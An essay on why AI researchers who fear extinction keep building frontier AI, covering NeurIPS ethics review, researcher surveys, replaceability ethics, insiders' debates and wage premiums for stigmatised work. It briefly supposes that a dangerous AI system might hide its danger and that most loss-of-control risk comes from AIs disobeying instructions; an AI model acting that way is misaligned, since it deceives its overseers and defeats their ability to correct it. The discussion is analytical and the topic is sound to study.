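The NeurIPS code arguably already covers the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence. Authors should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could injure or kill people, including through side effects, and the code's reading list includes an introduction to AI safety. A reviewer who feared that a paper would hasten the arrival of uncontrolled superintelligence could tick "safety and security" and explain why.

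NeurIPS reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers in 2023, including 122 for bias or discrimination, 91 for privacy and security, 83 for inadequate evaluation and 76 for harmful applications, with some papers in several groups. The chairs' reports for 2021 to 2023 don't mention any paper flagged for making AI more capable. There may still have been some, since the reports describe common problems and most flags stay private. But part of a NeurIPS reviewer's job is to reward capability gains, and the top score on the 2026 form is for papers with "groundbreaking impact on one or more areas of AI".

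NeurIPS best-paper awards also show that researchers admire work that makes AI more capable. In 2020, the first year of impact statements, one of the three awards went to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. The paper helped persuade the field that larger models would be better at a wide range of tasks. Its required impact statement concentrated on misuse, bias and energy use. In 2025, one of the awards went to *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "New Goal-Reaching Capabilities". That paper describes a university experiment with simulated robots and is no cause for alarm.

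The weapons rule shows that NeurIPS can refuse work because of its purpose. A similar rule might exclude research whose primary goal is to build superintelligence, but hardly any papers would break it, because a typical author claims to have made training 10% cheaper or raised a score on a mathematics test, and could honestly deny any larger aim.

The larger problem is that the most worrying work never reaches a reviewer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own technical report and withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Frontier labs still send papers to conferences, including many on safety, but they don't have to submit a training run for review. Rejection also doesn't keep a paper secret, because NeurIPS lets authors post their work online before and during review.

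The labs also have influence inside the conferences. Large technology companies sponsor the conferences and recruit at them, and company researchers write and review many of the papers. Iason Gabriel, who chaired the 2020 trial of ethics review, worked at DeepMind. One of the two ethics chairs for 2026 works at Microsoft Research, whose parent company is a major investor in OpenAI, and the other works at Intel. These ties don't mean that the organizers favor their employers, and Raji, who helped run the process in 2021 and 2022, is a well-known critic of the industry's products. But the conflict-of-interest rules only keep reviewers away from papers by their own colleagues, close contacts and recent co-authors, so an employee of one frontier lab could rule on a proposal that would embarrass all the labs.

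Company money may also give the organisers their best means of pressure. NeurIPS held an expo in 2025 with 50 demonstrations, talks and workshops, and labs value the chance to meet graduate students. The organisers could refuse sponsorship and recruiting space to a company that trained frontier models without outside evaluation of its safeguards, whether or not it submitted any papers. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, already applies to institutions that support the event as well as to individuals. Refusing sponsors would cost NeurIPS money, and some attendees would resent losing the job fair.

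### Free inquiry, box-ticking and competence

Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the process in 2022, wanted norms that guide and educate, and opposed punishing authors for "advancing technically relevant and important research". People who value free inquiry would go further and say that reviewers should judge only whether a result is true and interesting, because a conference that rejects dangerous ideas may soon reject unpopular ones. One answer is that rejection doesn't silence authors, who can post their papers online the same day. Reviewers also already turn down most submissions, often because they find the question dull, and the ban on weapons papers has not led to bans on unpopular theories.

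If NeurIPS rejected papers that advance capabilities, the rule would restrict university researchers who publish, while frontier labs continued their work in private. Outsiders would know less about how frontier models work, and the labs would not slow down. A conference would therefore do better to put conditions on sponsorship, or on papers that report very large training runs, than to reject all capabilities research.

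Another complaint is that statements and checklists become a ritual. The ICML stock text makes this easy, and in 2021 authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews they received. NeurIPS has since tried out an automated checker. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the trial, in which volunteers had a language model check their answers for 234 papers before submitting them. Most of those who filled in a survey afterwards found it useful, but the researchers also showed that an author could get better marks from the checker by making up justifications. Ethics review has had an effect, however, when a decision-maker asked for something specific. The eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 all got in after their authors agreed to changes, and some other authors improved their papers voluntarily.

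The remaining concern is whether reviewers are competent to judge work on superintelligence. Most are engineers or students, and even the specialists often disagreed over bias and consent, where they had far more experience to draw on. But technical reviewers are also inconsistent, and the field still uses peer review. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

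Rules are easier for reviewers to apply when they name something reviewers can look up. NeurIPS keeps a list of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, and in 2021 the chairs used a text search to find papers that relied on them. A conference could similarly ask anyone who reports a training run above a stated amount of computing power to name the outside body that tested the model. Reviewers could check that without taking a position on extinction risk. People who want to argue about the goal of superintelligence itself can do so in the position-paper tracks that ICML opened in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. A 2025 paper in the ICML track urged the field to stop treating artificial general intelligence as its guiding aim, arguing mainly that the goal is vague and distorts research.

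## Why researchers who fear extinction still build frontier AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers, including those who publish at NeurIPS and ICML, four times since 2016. In its most quoted question, it asks how likely future advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers therefore cover futures in which people survive but are permanently disempowered, as well as extinction.

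In 2022 the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions in 2023, and the median was again 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version. AI Impacts' latest survey, run in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this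 spread that the field can't agree on anything.

Only about one in ten of the 19,874 people whom AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied. Employees of frontier labs are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts uses published papers to find people to invite and the labs publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, who organised the 2018 journal boycott, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the point of view of people who already fear extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser replies that critics misunderstand and underrate its method. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This is compatible with the survey's findings, because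 someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about disinformation from day to day.

Some well-known insiders and former insiders give higher figures than the median researcher.

| Person | Where they work or worked | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
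| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% for extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% for extinction |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a joint slowdown |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because they refer to different events over different periods. Amodei's figure, from a September 2025 conference, covers bad outcomes in general. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no date and treats the figure for Marcus Williams as a press report. Nanda calls his own estimate absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former lab staff.

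Samuel Marks, who observed that senior staff worry more, thought the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both reasons apply to companies, and an individual researcher needs another reason to keep working for one.

### People who think the risk small, or the work good

Many researchers don't need to justify building AI, because they don't expect a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. He argues that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate others, and that engineers will make advanced systems safe by refining them gradually, as they did with jet engines. He also doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

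In 2025, an OpenAI employee made a different argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. He thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that there was only a tiny chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. He reasoned that killing everyone is very hard, that few would want to do it, and that many people would act to prevent it once they saw what such systems were like. He felt good about making OpenAI's models more capable because the technology helps people. He opposed a pause, partly because computing power would build up during it and make progress more sudden afterwards, but he would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

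This argument relies on people noticing the danger in time. A system clever enough to be dangerous might hide that danger, as David Robinson warned when he left OpenAI. But a researcher who expects a long series of smaller accidents first can reasonably think society will react to them, as it partly did in 2026.

Other researchers accept that the risk is substantial and think the benefits justify it. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of extinction, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considered only the interests of people already alive.

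A rough calculation shows why that restriction matters. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. If superintelligence immediately ended all other deaths, a 13-year delay that removed the whole risk would lead to as many deaths as it prevented. At a risk of 1%, the break-even delay is about 16 months. However, superintelligence would not save everyone at once, and extinction would kill children as well as people of 90, so this calculation overstates the case for haste. The break-even delay would be shorter if waiting removed only part of the risk. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a far longer wait.

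Researchers who fear AI often have hopes for it too. Among the 2023 respondents who expected more harm than good, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. In December 2024, 34% of those surveyed would have been most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% at the current pace. Opinion may have shifted since, but the available surveys cannot show whether it has, because they asked different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

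A few people in the labs carry on because they think superintelligent AIs are more deserving than humans. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), Sun, a journalist who interviews lab staff off the record, recalls someone who held this view and worried that humans, whom they called "the monkeys", might stay in charge. She doesn't think the belief is common.

### Better that careful people lead

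In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei and his colleagues later applied much the same reasoning to OpenAI when they left to found Anthropic. In his resignation post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon wrote that Anthropic staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

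Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for seven years, gives the most detailed defence of this choice in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He still thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. He argues that a frontier company can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of danger, and support regulation.

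Every company can use this argument against the others. If OpenAI must lead because Google is careless, and Anthropic must lead because OpenAI is, all three will race, and at most one can be the most careful. The argument also works only if the leader gives up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to halt, but in the autumn it delayed its next large training run.

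The leaders have some evidence that they can't safely stop alone. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have competitive models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public and fear antitrust cases if they agree to slow down together. But Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. If the leaders all mean such offers, each has less reason to say that the others would never stop. SMARTmania reports that Irving argues the companies overstate how much of this is a coordination problem and could stop by themselves. Coxon thinks that rushing to make superintelligence safe during a race would require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

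### Safety research on the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers must study such models to learn how to prevent those dangers. An engineer can't test a method for supervising models smarter than their supervisors if all the available models are less intelligent than the supervisors.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He concedes the main objection to this work, that most of the risk of losing control comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He took the job anyway because he thought it suited him unusually well and he wanted to see whether the safety plans he had written as an outsider would work in practice.

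Outside researchers can do some of this work. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but at OpenAI's invitation. A company can refuse access or limit what outsiders see. Staff can study a model during training and may be able to change it.

The argument gives an alignment researcher a reason to work at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't explain why someone who makes pretraining more efficient should stay, unless safety researchers need that person's models. Safety researchers do need strong models to study, but they already have models they cannot reliably control. Another generation would bring new dangers to study without solving the old ones. People who defend capabilities work this way therefore have to show that what researchers learn about safety from the next model will outweigh the danger it adds.

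### If I don't do it, someone else will

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The claim that a replacement would do a refused job about as well is called replaceability, and philosophers were arguing about it long before anyone applied it to AI.

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job leaves their small children short of care. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the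 research with greater zeal.

Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell George to take the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams thought many people would doubt this advice. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, not just for what their choices allow to happen. George has built his life partly on opposing these weapons. Telling him to drop that opposition because of what another chemist would do treats him as a channel for other people's plans, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

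Carlsmith's situation resembles George's. Carlsmith considers the whole AI industry dangerous, but he joined a company in it because he expected the result to be better. Williams's objection will persuade him only if he accepts that people are specially responsible for their own actions. Refusing can also do harm. If George turns down the job to keep his conscience clean, and his replacement speeds up a weapon that kills thousands, those people die partly because he refused.

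Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noticed that people use these words to claim either that somebody else will do the same thing anyway or that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second claim, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a tiny contribution to a harm counts as a fraction of it, not zero.

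Even on a large team, each AI researcher's share of the expected harm can be large. If 5,000 researchers together create a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, or 160,000 per researcher when divided equally. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% therefore can't use the size of the team as an excuse.

Being replaceable is a better excuse, and Glover took it seriously. If a refusal changes nothing, someone who cares only about results has little reason to refuse. But he thought people often overlook how a refusal affects others, such as colleagues who follow the example, and the person's own later conduct. In AI, the excuse is also hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers can influence a lab from inside. A researcher whom the lab could replace within weeks probably has little say over what it does, while one with real influence is probably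 hard to replace, so their leaving matters more.

### What one departure changes

The loss to a lab can be written as a short formula. Let c be the leaver's share of the lab's progress, t the months until a replacement is working, r the replacement's output as a fraction of the leaver's, and T the months the leaver would otherwise have stayed. The lab loses

c × [t + (1 − r) × (T − t)]

months of progress. The t inside the brackets is the time when nobody does the job, and the rest is the gap between the leaver and the replacement over the remaining months. The following inputs are invented but plausible.

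| | Junior engineer | Leading researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's progress (c) | 0.05% | 2% |
| Months to replace (t) | 3 | 6 |
| Replacement's output (r) | 95% | 70% |
| Months they would have stayed (T) | 36 | 36 |
| Progress lost | 0.0023 months, or under two hours | 0.3 months, or about nine days |

For the junior engineer, the term in brackets is 3 + 0.05 × 33, or 4.65 months, and refusing would delay the lab by 0.05% of that, which is less than two hours. For the leading researcher, the term is 6 + 0.3 × 30, or 15 months, and refusing would delay the lab by 2% of that, or about nine days. If the junior engineer's replacement were a zealot like George's rival and worked 10% better than the engineer, refusing would speed the lab up by about seven minutes.

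A departure can also influence other people. If the junior engineer explains the decision publicly and this raises the chance of a six-month halt by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds an expected delay of about four hours, more than twice the direct effect. If the leading researcher persuades one equally valuable colleague to leave too, the delay doubles to 18 days. This influence is the least certain part of the estimate, and it disappears if the person leaving says nothing. The direct loss to the industry as a whole can also disappear if that person joins a rival.

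By this estimate, a junior engineer who says "it makes no difference" is nearly right about the lab's speed but may be wrong about other effects. A leading researcher who says the same is wrong about the speed too. Thirty such departures, each slowing the lab by nine days, would delay it by about nine months if their effects simply added up. The same formula applies to safety researchers, except that the lab loses safety work.

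### Fatalism

Fatalists go beyond the claim that any one researcher is replaceable and say that nobody can stop the whole project. Coxon told *Time* that there was an atmosphere "of almost resignation" at the labs, where people had accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces for training AI models, hold a cheerful version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people discover technologies more or less when the groundwork is ready, and that the only choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to do it.

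Even if superintelligence is inevitable, people can still affect when it arrives, and someone who thinks that making it safe will take 30 years should care very much whether it arrives in five years or 35. The biologists' halt on mirror life also counts against the idea that scientists always build what they can foresee, though AI companies are much further along than the biologists were, so the fatalists may still be right about AI.

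Fatalism can also be self-fulfilling. If the staff of every lab believe the other labs will keep building, none of them will stop, and their predictions will come true.

### Nanda and Soares on influence from inside

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside neural networks. He said in the Palisade interviews that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. In the autumn of 2025, he argued at greater length on LessWrong for staying at the lab, when a post urged safety researchers at the labs to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race.

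Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose personal pledge rules out capabilities work, replied that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it from killing everyone seemed "really bad". Nanda agreed on this point but thought a ban was politically hopeless. He thought a public statement from him would either go unnoticed or annoy senior people at his company, who might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers, and that an internal memo would do more. He also doubted that even 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly call for everything to stop.

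His main opponent was Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares said politicians couldn't tell whether the danger was real, partly because the labs' own researchers rarely said the world should stop. He saw a big difference between warning of risk and asking the government to shut down every lab, including one's own employer. He believed that a dozen respected people saying this inside one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say.

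The two also disagreed about what researchers should do if an employer restricts what they say publicly. Nanda expected that anyone who used podcasts to call the race insane would lose permission to give interviews, which he regarded as normal for any large company. Soares replied that a researcher who had to keep quiet about the danger was lending the company credibility, and should leave and say why. Companies justify their risky work partly by pointing to their alignment research, so he thought politicians would take notice if all the alignment researchers resigned. Nanda doubted it, because many other employees train models to follow instructions that are hard to specify, and a company could present their work to politicians as alignment.

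A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind said he had once agreed with Nanda. He remembered being afraid to speak out at OpenAI even when he hardly cared about keeping his job, and he came to think that most people there were watching each other instead of acting on their own beliefs. Another person replied that opinion in Washington had shifted because people used ChatGPT and saw what it could do, and that a few brave statements had little effect on it.

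The events of 2026 gave both sides some support. Hubinger and Marks agreed in public that AI might kill everyone and kept their jobs, so Nanda may have overestimated the risk of speaking out, at least at Anthropic. When Coxon resigned, a colleague wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times, which suggests that he changed what staff would say openly more than what they believed. Nolan attributes the summer's training pauses partly to the employees' July letter, the kind of inside influence Nanda favours. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best model at the time. In November, Mint, citing Axios, reported that researchers and executives were still divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models.

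### Bengio's appeal and the replies to it

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He begins by recalling that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find a solution in time, but ChatGPT made this impossible to believe.

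Bengio did not condemn researchers who stay at AI companies. He granted that they have "real reasons", above all far better access to information and resources than outsiders have. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' wish to ship the next model. He rejected the claim that America must get there before China, and each American company's claim that it alone would behave morally. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time. He offered researchers an alternative in LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design and won't deceive people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

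Carlsmith and Nanda answered much of this before Bengio wrote. Carlsmith agrees that holding back dangerous AI is extremely important, but says people inside the companies can help, for instance by producing credible evidence of danger. He also thinks the world should not rely on restraint alone, since a pause is useful mainly if somebody uses the time to learn how to make AI safe. He joined Anthropic even though he shares the worry that it already employs too many of the people who care about safety.

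The appeal also has a weakness that Bengio didn't discuss. The people most likely to follow a letter headed "If you prioritize safety" are the safety staff, and losing them slows a lab less than losing pretraining researchers would. Bengio could answer that LawZero needs both groups, and that a researcher who joins it still works on safety. His own influence is an argument for leaving, since he briefed the UN Security Council shortly before he wrote the letter, without a frontier lab's backing. But Altman and Amodei spoke at the same meeting, and he said their speeches were very similar to his.

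### Sincere and motivated reasoning

Bengio accuses his younger self of motivated reasoning, in which he reached the conclusion he wanted and found the arguments afterwards. Lab staff face the same temptation and have salaries and shares to protect, so outsiders need a better test of their reasoning than how sincere they sound.

Coxon, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), wrote that AI executives soften their language for the press and express fear behind closed doors. This counts against the common suspicion that the labs talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. If the fear were only marketing, executives would express it more strongly in public than in private.

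Marks's remark that senior staff worry more also complicates the simplest explanation, that people with the most to lose persuade themselves the risk is small. But someone can be honest about the risk and still be biased about what follows from it. A person with a great deal of money and status at stake may sincerely believe both that there is a 25% chance of disaster and, with less evidence, that the world is safer if their company leads. Self-interest is more likely to distort the second belief, because that belief lets them keep the job.

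Several kinds of evidence could separate honest error from self-deception:

- Researchers could write down, before the event, what would make them leave. Their colleagues could then see whether they went when it happened or moved the line.
- A survey could ask the same people for their estimates before they joined a lab and a few years later, and compare them with people who turned down similar offers.
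- Staff could judge a rival's reasons by the standard they apply to their own. An Anthropic employee who finds OpenAI's case for leading absurd should be able to say which premise differs.

Some researchers have said what would make them stop. Carlsmith wrote down his views on AI risk before he joined, so readers can check later whether they have changed, and he would regard restrictions on his writing as a strong reason to leave. Nanda's condition, that his work must reduce the risk, is harder to check because he would be the judge. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before he moved to Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade others to act or merely make people laugh. That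 is reasonable, but it would excuse continuing in almost any case where the evidence was doubtful.

No larger comparison is available, because the AI Impacts surveys reach too few lab staff and Palisade chose its interviewees through its own contacts. Palisade warns that they are not representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, said viewers should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

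In the 2025 LessWrong exchange, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and said that a global halt to capabilities progress for some decades would be better. He thought his own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, though he saw it as a drawback that the work sped up AI. He said he would probably quit if he believed that large fractions of the people at other labs felt as he did, but he did not think they did. He compared his situation to a game against an opponent who betrays you whatever you do, where cooperating achieves nothing.

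If a researcher is right that other labs would continue without him, he has a reason to stay. But if many researchers at those labs are also waiting for others to stop first, they are all mistaken about each other, and they could learn this from the running total of signatures on a pledge to stop once enough people have signed.

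## Pay, equity and access to compute as counterweights to stigma

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public looked down on their work. He expected their pay to fall if the prejudice faded, because more people would then go on the stage. Economists call extra pay for unpleasant or disreputable work a compensating differential. If AI researchers came to see building superintelligence as disreputable, the labs could respond by paying more. How much the stigma slowed them would depend partly on how much more they had to pay.

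### What the last person hired demands

Suppose that 5,000 researchers are able to do frontier work and the labs need 1,000 of them. The premium each would need over an ordinary salary to do the work despite any qualms is spread evenly from nothing to $1 million a year. The labs hire the people who ask for least, and the 1,000th asks for $200,000. They usually can't tell who would have come for less, so they pay everyone that premium, at a total cost of $200 million a year. On average, the people they hire would have accepted $100,000, and those with no qualms get the biggest windfall.

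If the field's disapproval doubles the pay each person demands, the 1,000th person asks for $400,000 and the total pay bill rises by $200 million to $400 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, so the labs could cover the increase with less than 3% of that amount.

Higher pay fails to attract enough researchers only when too many refuse at any price. The table assumes that these refusers are spread evenly across the range of pay demands.

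| Share who refuse at any price | Researchers left | Premium for the 1,000th | Labs' yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $200,000 | $200 million |
| 50% | 2,500 | $400,000 | $400 million |
| 75% | 1,250 | $800,000 | $800 million |
| 80% | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 90% | 500 | None is high enough | Half the posts stay empty |

If 90% refused, the labs would have to manage with 500 people, train less experienced researchers or give more of the research to AI systems.

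In practice, the refusers would probably come mostly from those who already had the strongest doubts. If the 4,000 most reluctant researchers refused frontier work, the labs would lose nobody, because they would not have hired them anyway, and the premium would stay at $200,000. A campaign for refusal has to win over some of the 1,000 least troubled researchers to affect the labs' hiring or the premium.

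Stigma could have more effect on a small specialty. Suppose 60 people know how to run the largest pretraining projects and the labs need 40 of them. The premium would then be about $667,000, and 21 refusals would leave a post empty, compared with 4,001 in the larger pool. The labs could train replacements, but this takes time.

The example also assumes that nobody would accept less pay to do frontier work, but some people surely would, because they find it exciting or think it will cure diseases. If 1,000 of the 5,000 feel that way, the labs need no premium, even if the extra pay the others demand doubles.

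### Evidence from wages and experiments

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put the idea into a formula. A worker accepts a job if

wage − effort − (concern × immorality) ≥ what the worker could get elsewhere.

Immorality is how wrong people think the job is, and concern is how much a given worker minds doing work seen as wrong. Professional stigma would raise the immorality term for everyone, but a worker whose concern is zero would not react. The formula predicts that disreputable jobs pay more if enough workers care, and that the people who care least end up doing them (the selection effect).

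The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), comparing two advertising jobs, one for a product known to cause serious illness and one for the charity United Way. At equal pay, the charity would have too many applicants and the other employer too few, so the harmful job must pay more. When Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes and for the American Cancer Society, nearly nine in ten preferred the cancer charity, and on average they wanted about $24,000 more a year to switch. Students may overstate their scruples in a survey, but Frank also looked at what graduates earned. Nyborg's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* reports that Cornell graduates in more socially responsible jobs earned substantially less than others of the same sex with similar courses and grades.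 A study of more than 100,000 Norwegian employees also found lower wages at firms with a reputation for responsibility, but almost only among men.

Schneider and colleagues asked students and a broader Swiss sample to rate how moral or immoral industries are, then compared the ratings with a national wage survey. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. They controlled for workers' age and experience and industry size, among other factors, but a tobacco wholesaler might still pay well for reasons the data don't capture.

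They therefore ran an experiment in which only the morality of the work varied. They put 240 participants into markets of six. Each person named the lowest wage they would accept, and a computer hired the cheapest. The job was to advise a stranger which of ten options to choose. In the neutral markets, the worker recommended an option that paid the stranger and gave money to a UNICEF malaria fund. In the immoral markets, the worker had to recommend the only option that paid the stranger nothing and took a malaria treatment away from a child, while writing that it would save the most children. Everyone in the market could see photographs of those who took the job.

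Wages for the neutral job fell to about 2.90 Swiss francs, roughly the level expected under competition. The immoral job paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap did not close over 15 rounds, even though people who refused the job could see others earning the money.

Before the market opened, each participant played a dice game in which they could lie to earn more at someone else's expense, and just over a quarter lied. In the immoral markets, the liars offered to work 91% of the time, while the others did so 62% of the time. In the neutral markets, almost everyone offered to work.

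### When refusing changes nothing

A participant in that experiment could reduce the harm by refusing, since some posts might then stay empty. A further experiment by Schneider and colleagues, with 354 participants, removed this reason to refuse. Every round had four jobs, and computer workers filled any that people turned down. Those who took the immoral version of the job had to send out a false statement playing down gun deaths among children and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. They could pay 0.20 francs of their own to move less money.

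This is close to the position of George, Bernard Williams's chemist. People who cared only about results should have taken the job and reduced the harm it did. But the honest participants offered to do the immoral job 79% of the time, against 97% for those who had lied about the dice, and were about 21 percentage points less likely to end up doing it. In the last five rounds, the immoral job paid about 1.6 times as much as a matching job that moved money the other way. One participant left the session and gave up the earnings, knowing that leaving would make no difference to the donations.

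The argument that somebody else will do it anyway failed to persuade many of the people who minded most. If AI researchers are similar, stigma would keep some conscientious people out of the labs even if they accepted every premise of the case for working there.

Selection also affects what happens at work. Participants who had lied chose to pay to reduce the job's harm, or to increase its good in the moral version, in 16% of cases, compared with 40% for those who had not lied. If more honest people avoided a lab, it would presumably have fewer employees willing to delay a launch against their own interests.

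Unexpectedly, however, workers in the immoral job paid to reduce harm about twice as often as workers in the moral job paid to increase the good (34% against 17%). Higher wages seem to explain part of this, since people with more money can more easily afford to act on their principles. Some workers may also have wanted to make up for what they were doing. Well-paid lab staff who fund safety research may be doing something similar.

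The experiments involved students and stakes of a few francs, and lying about dice is only a rough guide to whether someone would build a dangerous machine. But Nyborg describes another experiment in which selection changed how groups behaved. Norwegian participants could join a "blue" group and receive 50 kroner each, or a "red" group and have the money go to the Red Cross. Members of each group then chose how much to put into a common pot, which the organisers doubled and shared out equally. Red groups gave more from the start and continued to do so over many rounds, while cooperation in the blue groups soon collapsed. By analogy, a lab that attracted only people who came for the money might struggle to keep them following a voluntary safety rule.

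### Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Stigmatized companies also seem to pay their executives extra to make up for the stigma. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, found that American executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives in other industries, a premium equal to 24% of average pay in the sample. Chief executives received the largest premium, $388,000. Among the three industries, the premium was largest in tobacco, which people arguably disapprove of most, and smallest in alcohol.

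Novak and Bilinski also examined whether the premium was larger at times and in places where disapproval was stronger. Tobacco companies based in states that spent more on preventing smoking paid a higher premium. Pay at firearms and military companies rose relative to others after a student murdered 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Companies in the three industries that gave more to charity or did more community work paid a smaller premium.

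The executives' careers suffered. Those who left one of these companies had 68% lower odds of finding a new job within five years, and tobacco chief executives held 35% fewer seats on other companies' boards. In the case of board seats, the stigma was among peers, since other companies' directors decide whom to invite.

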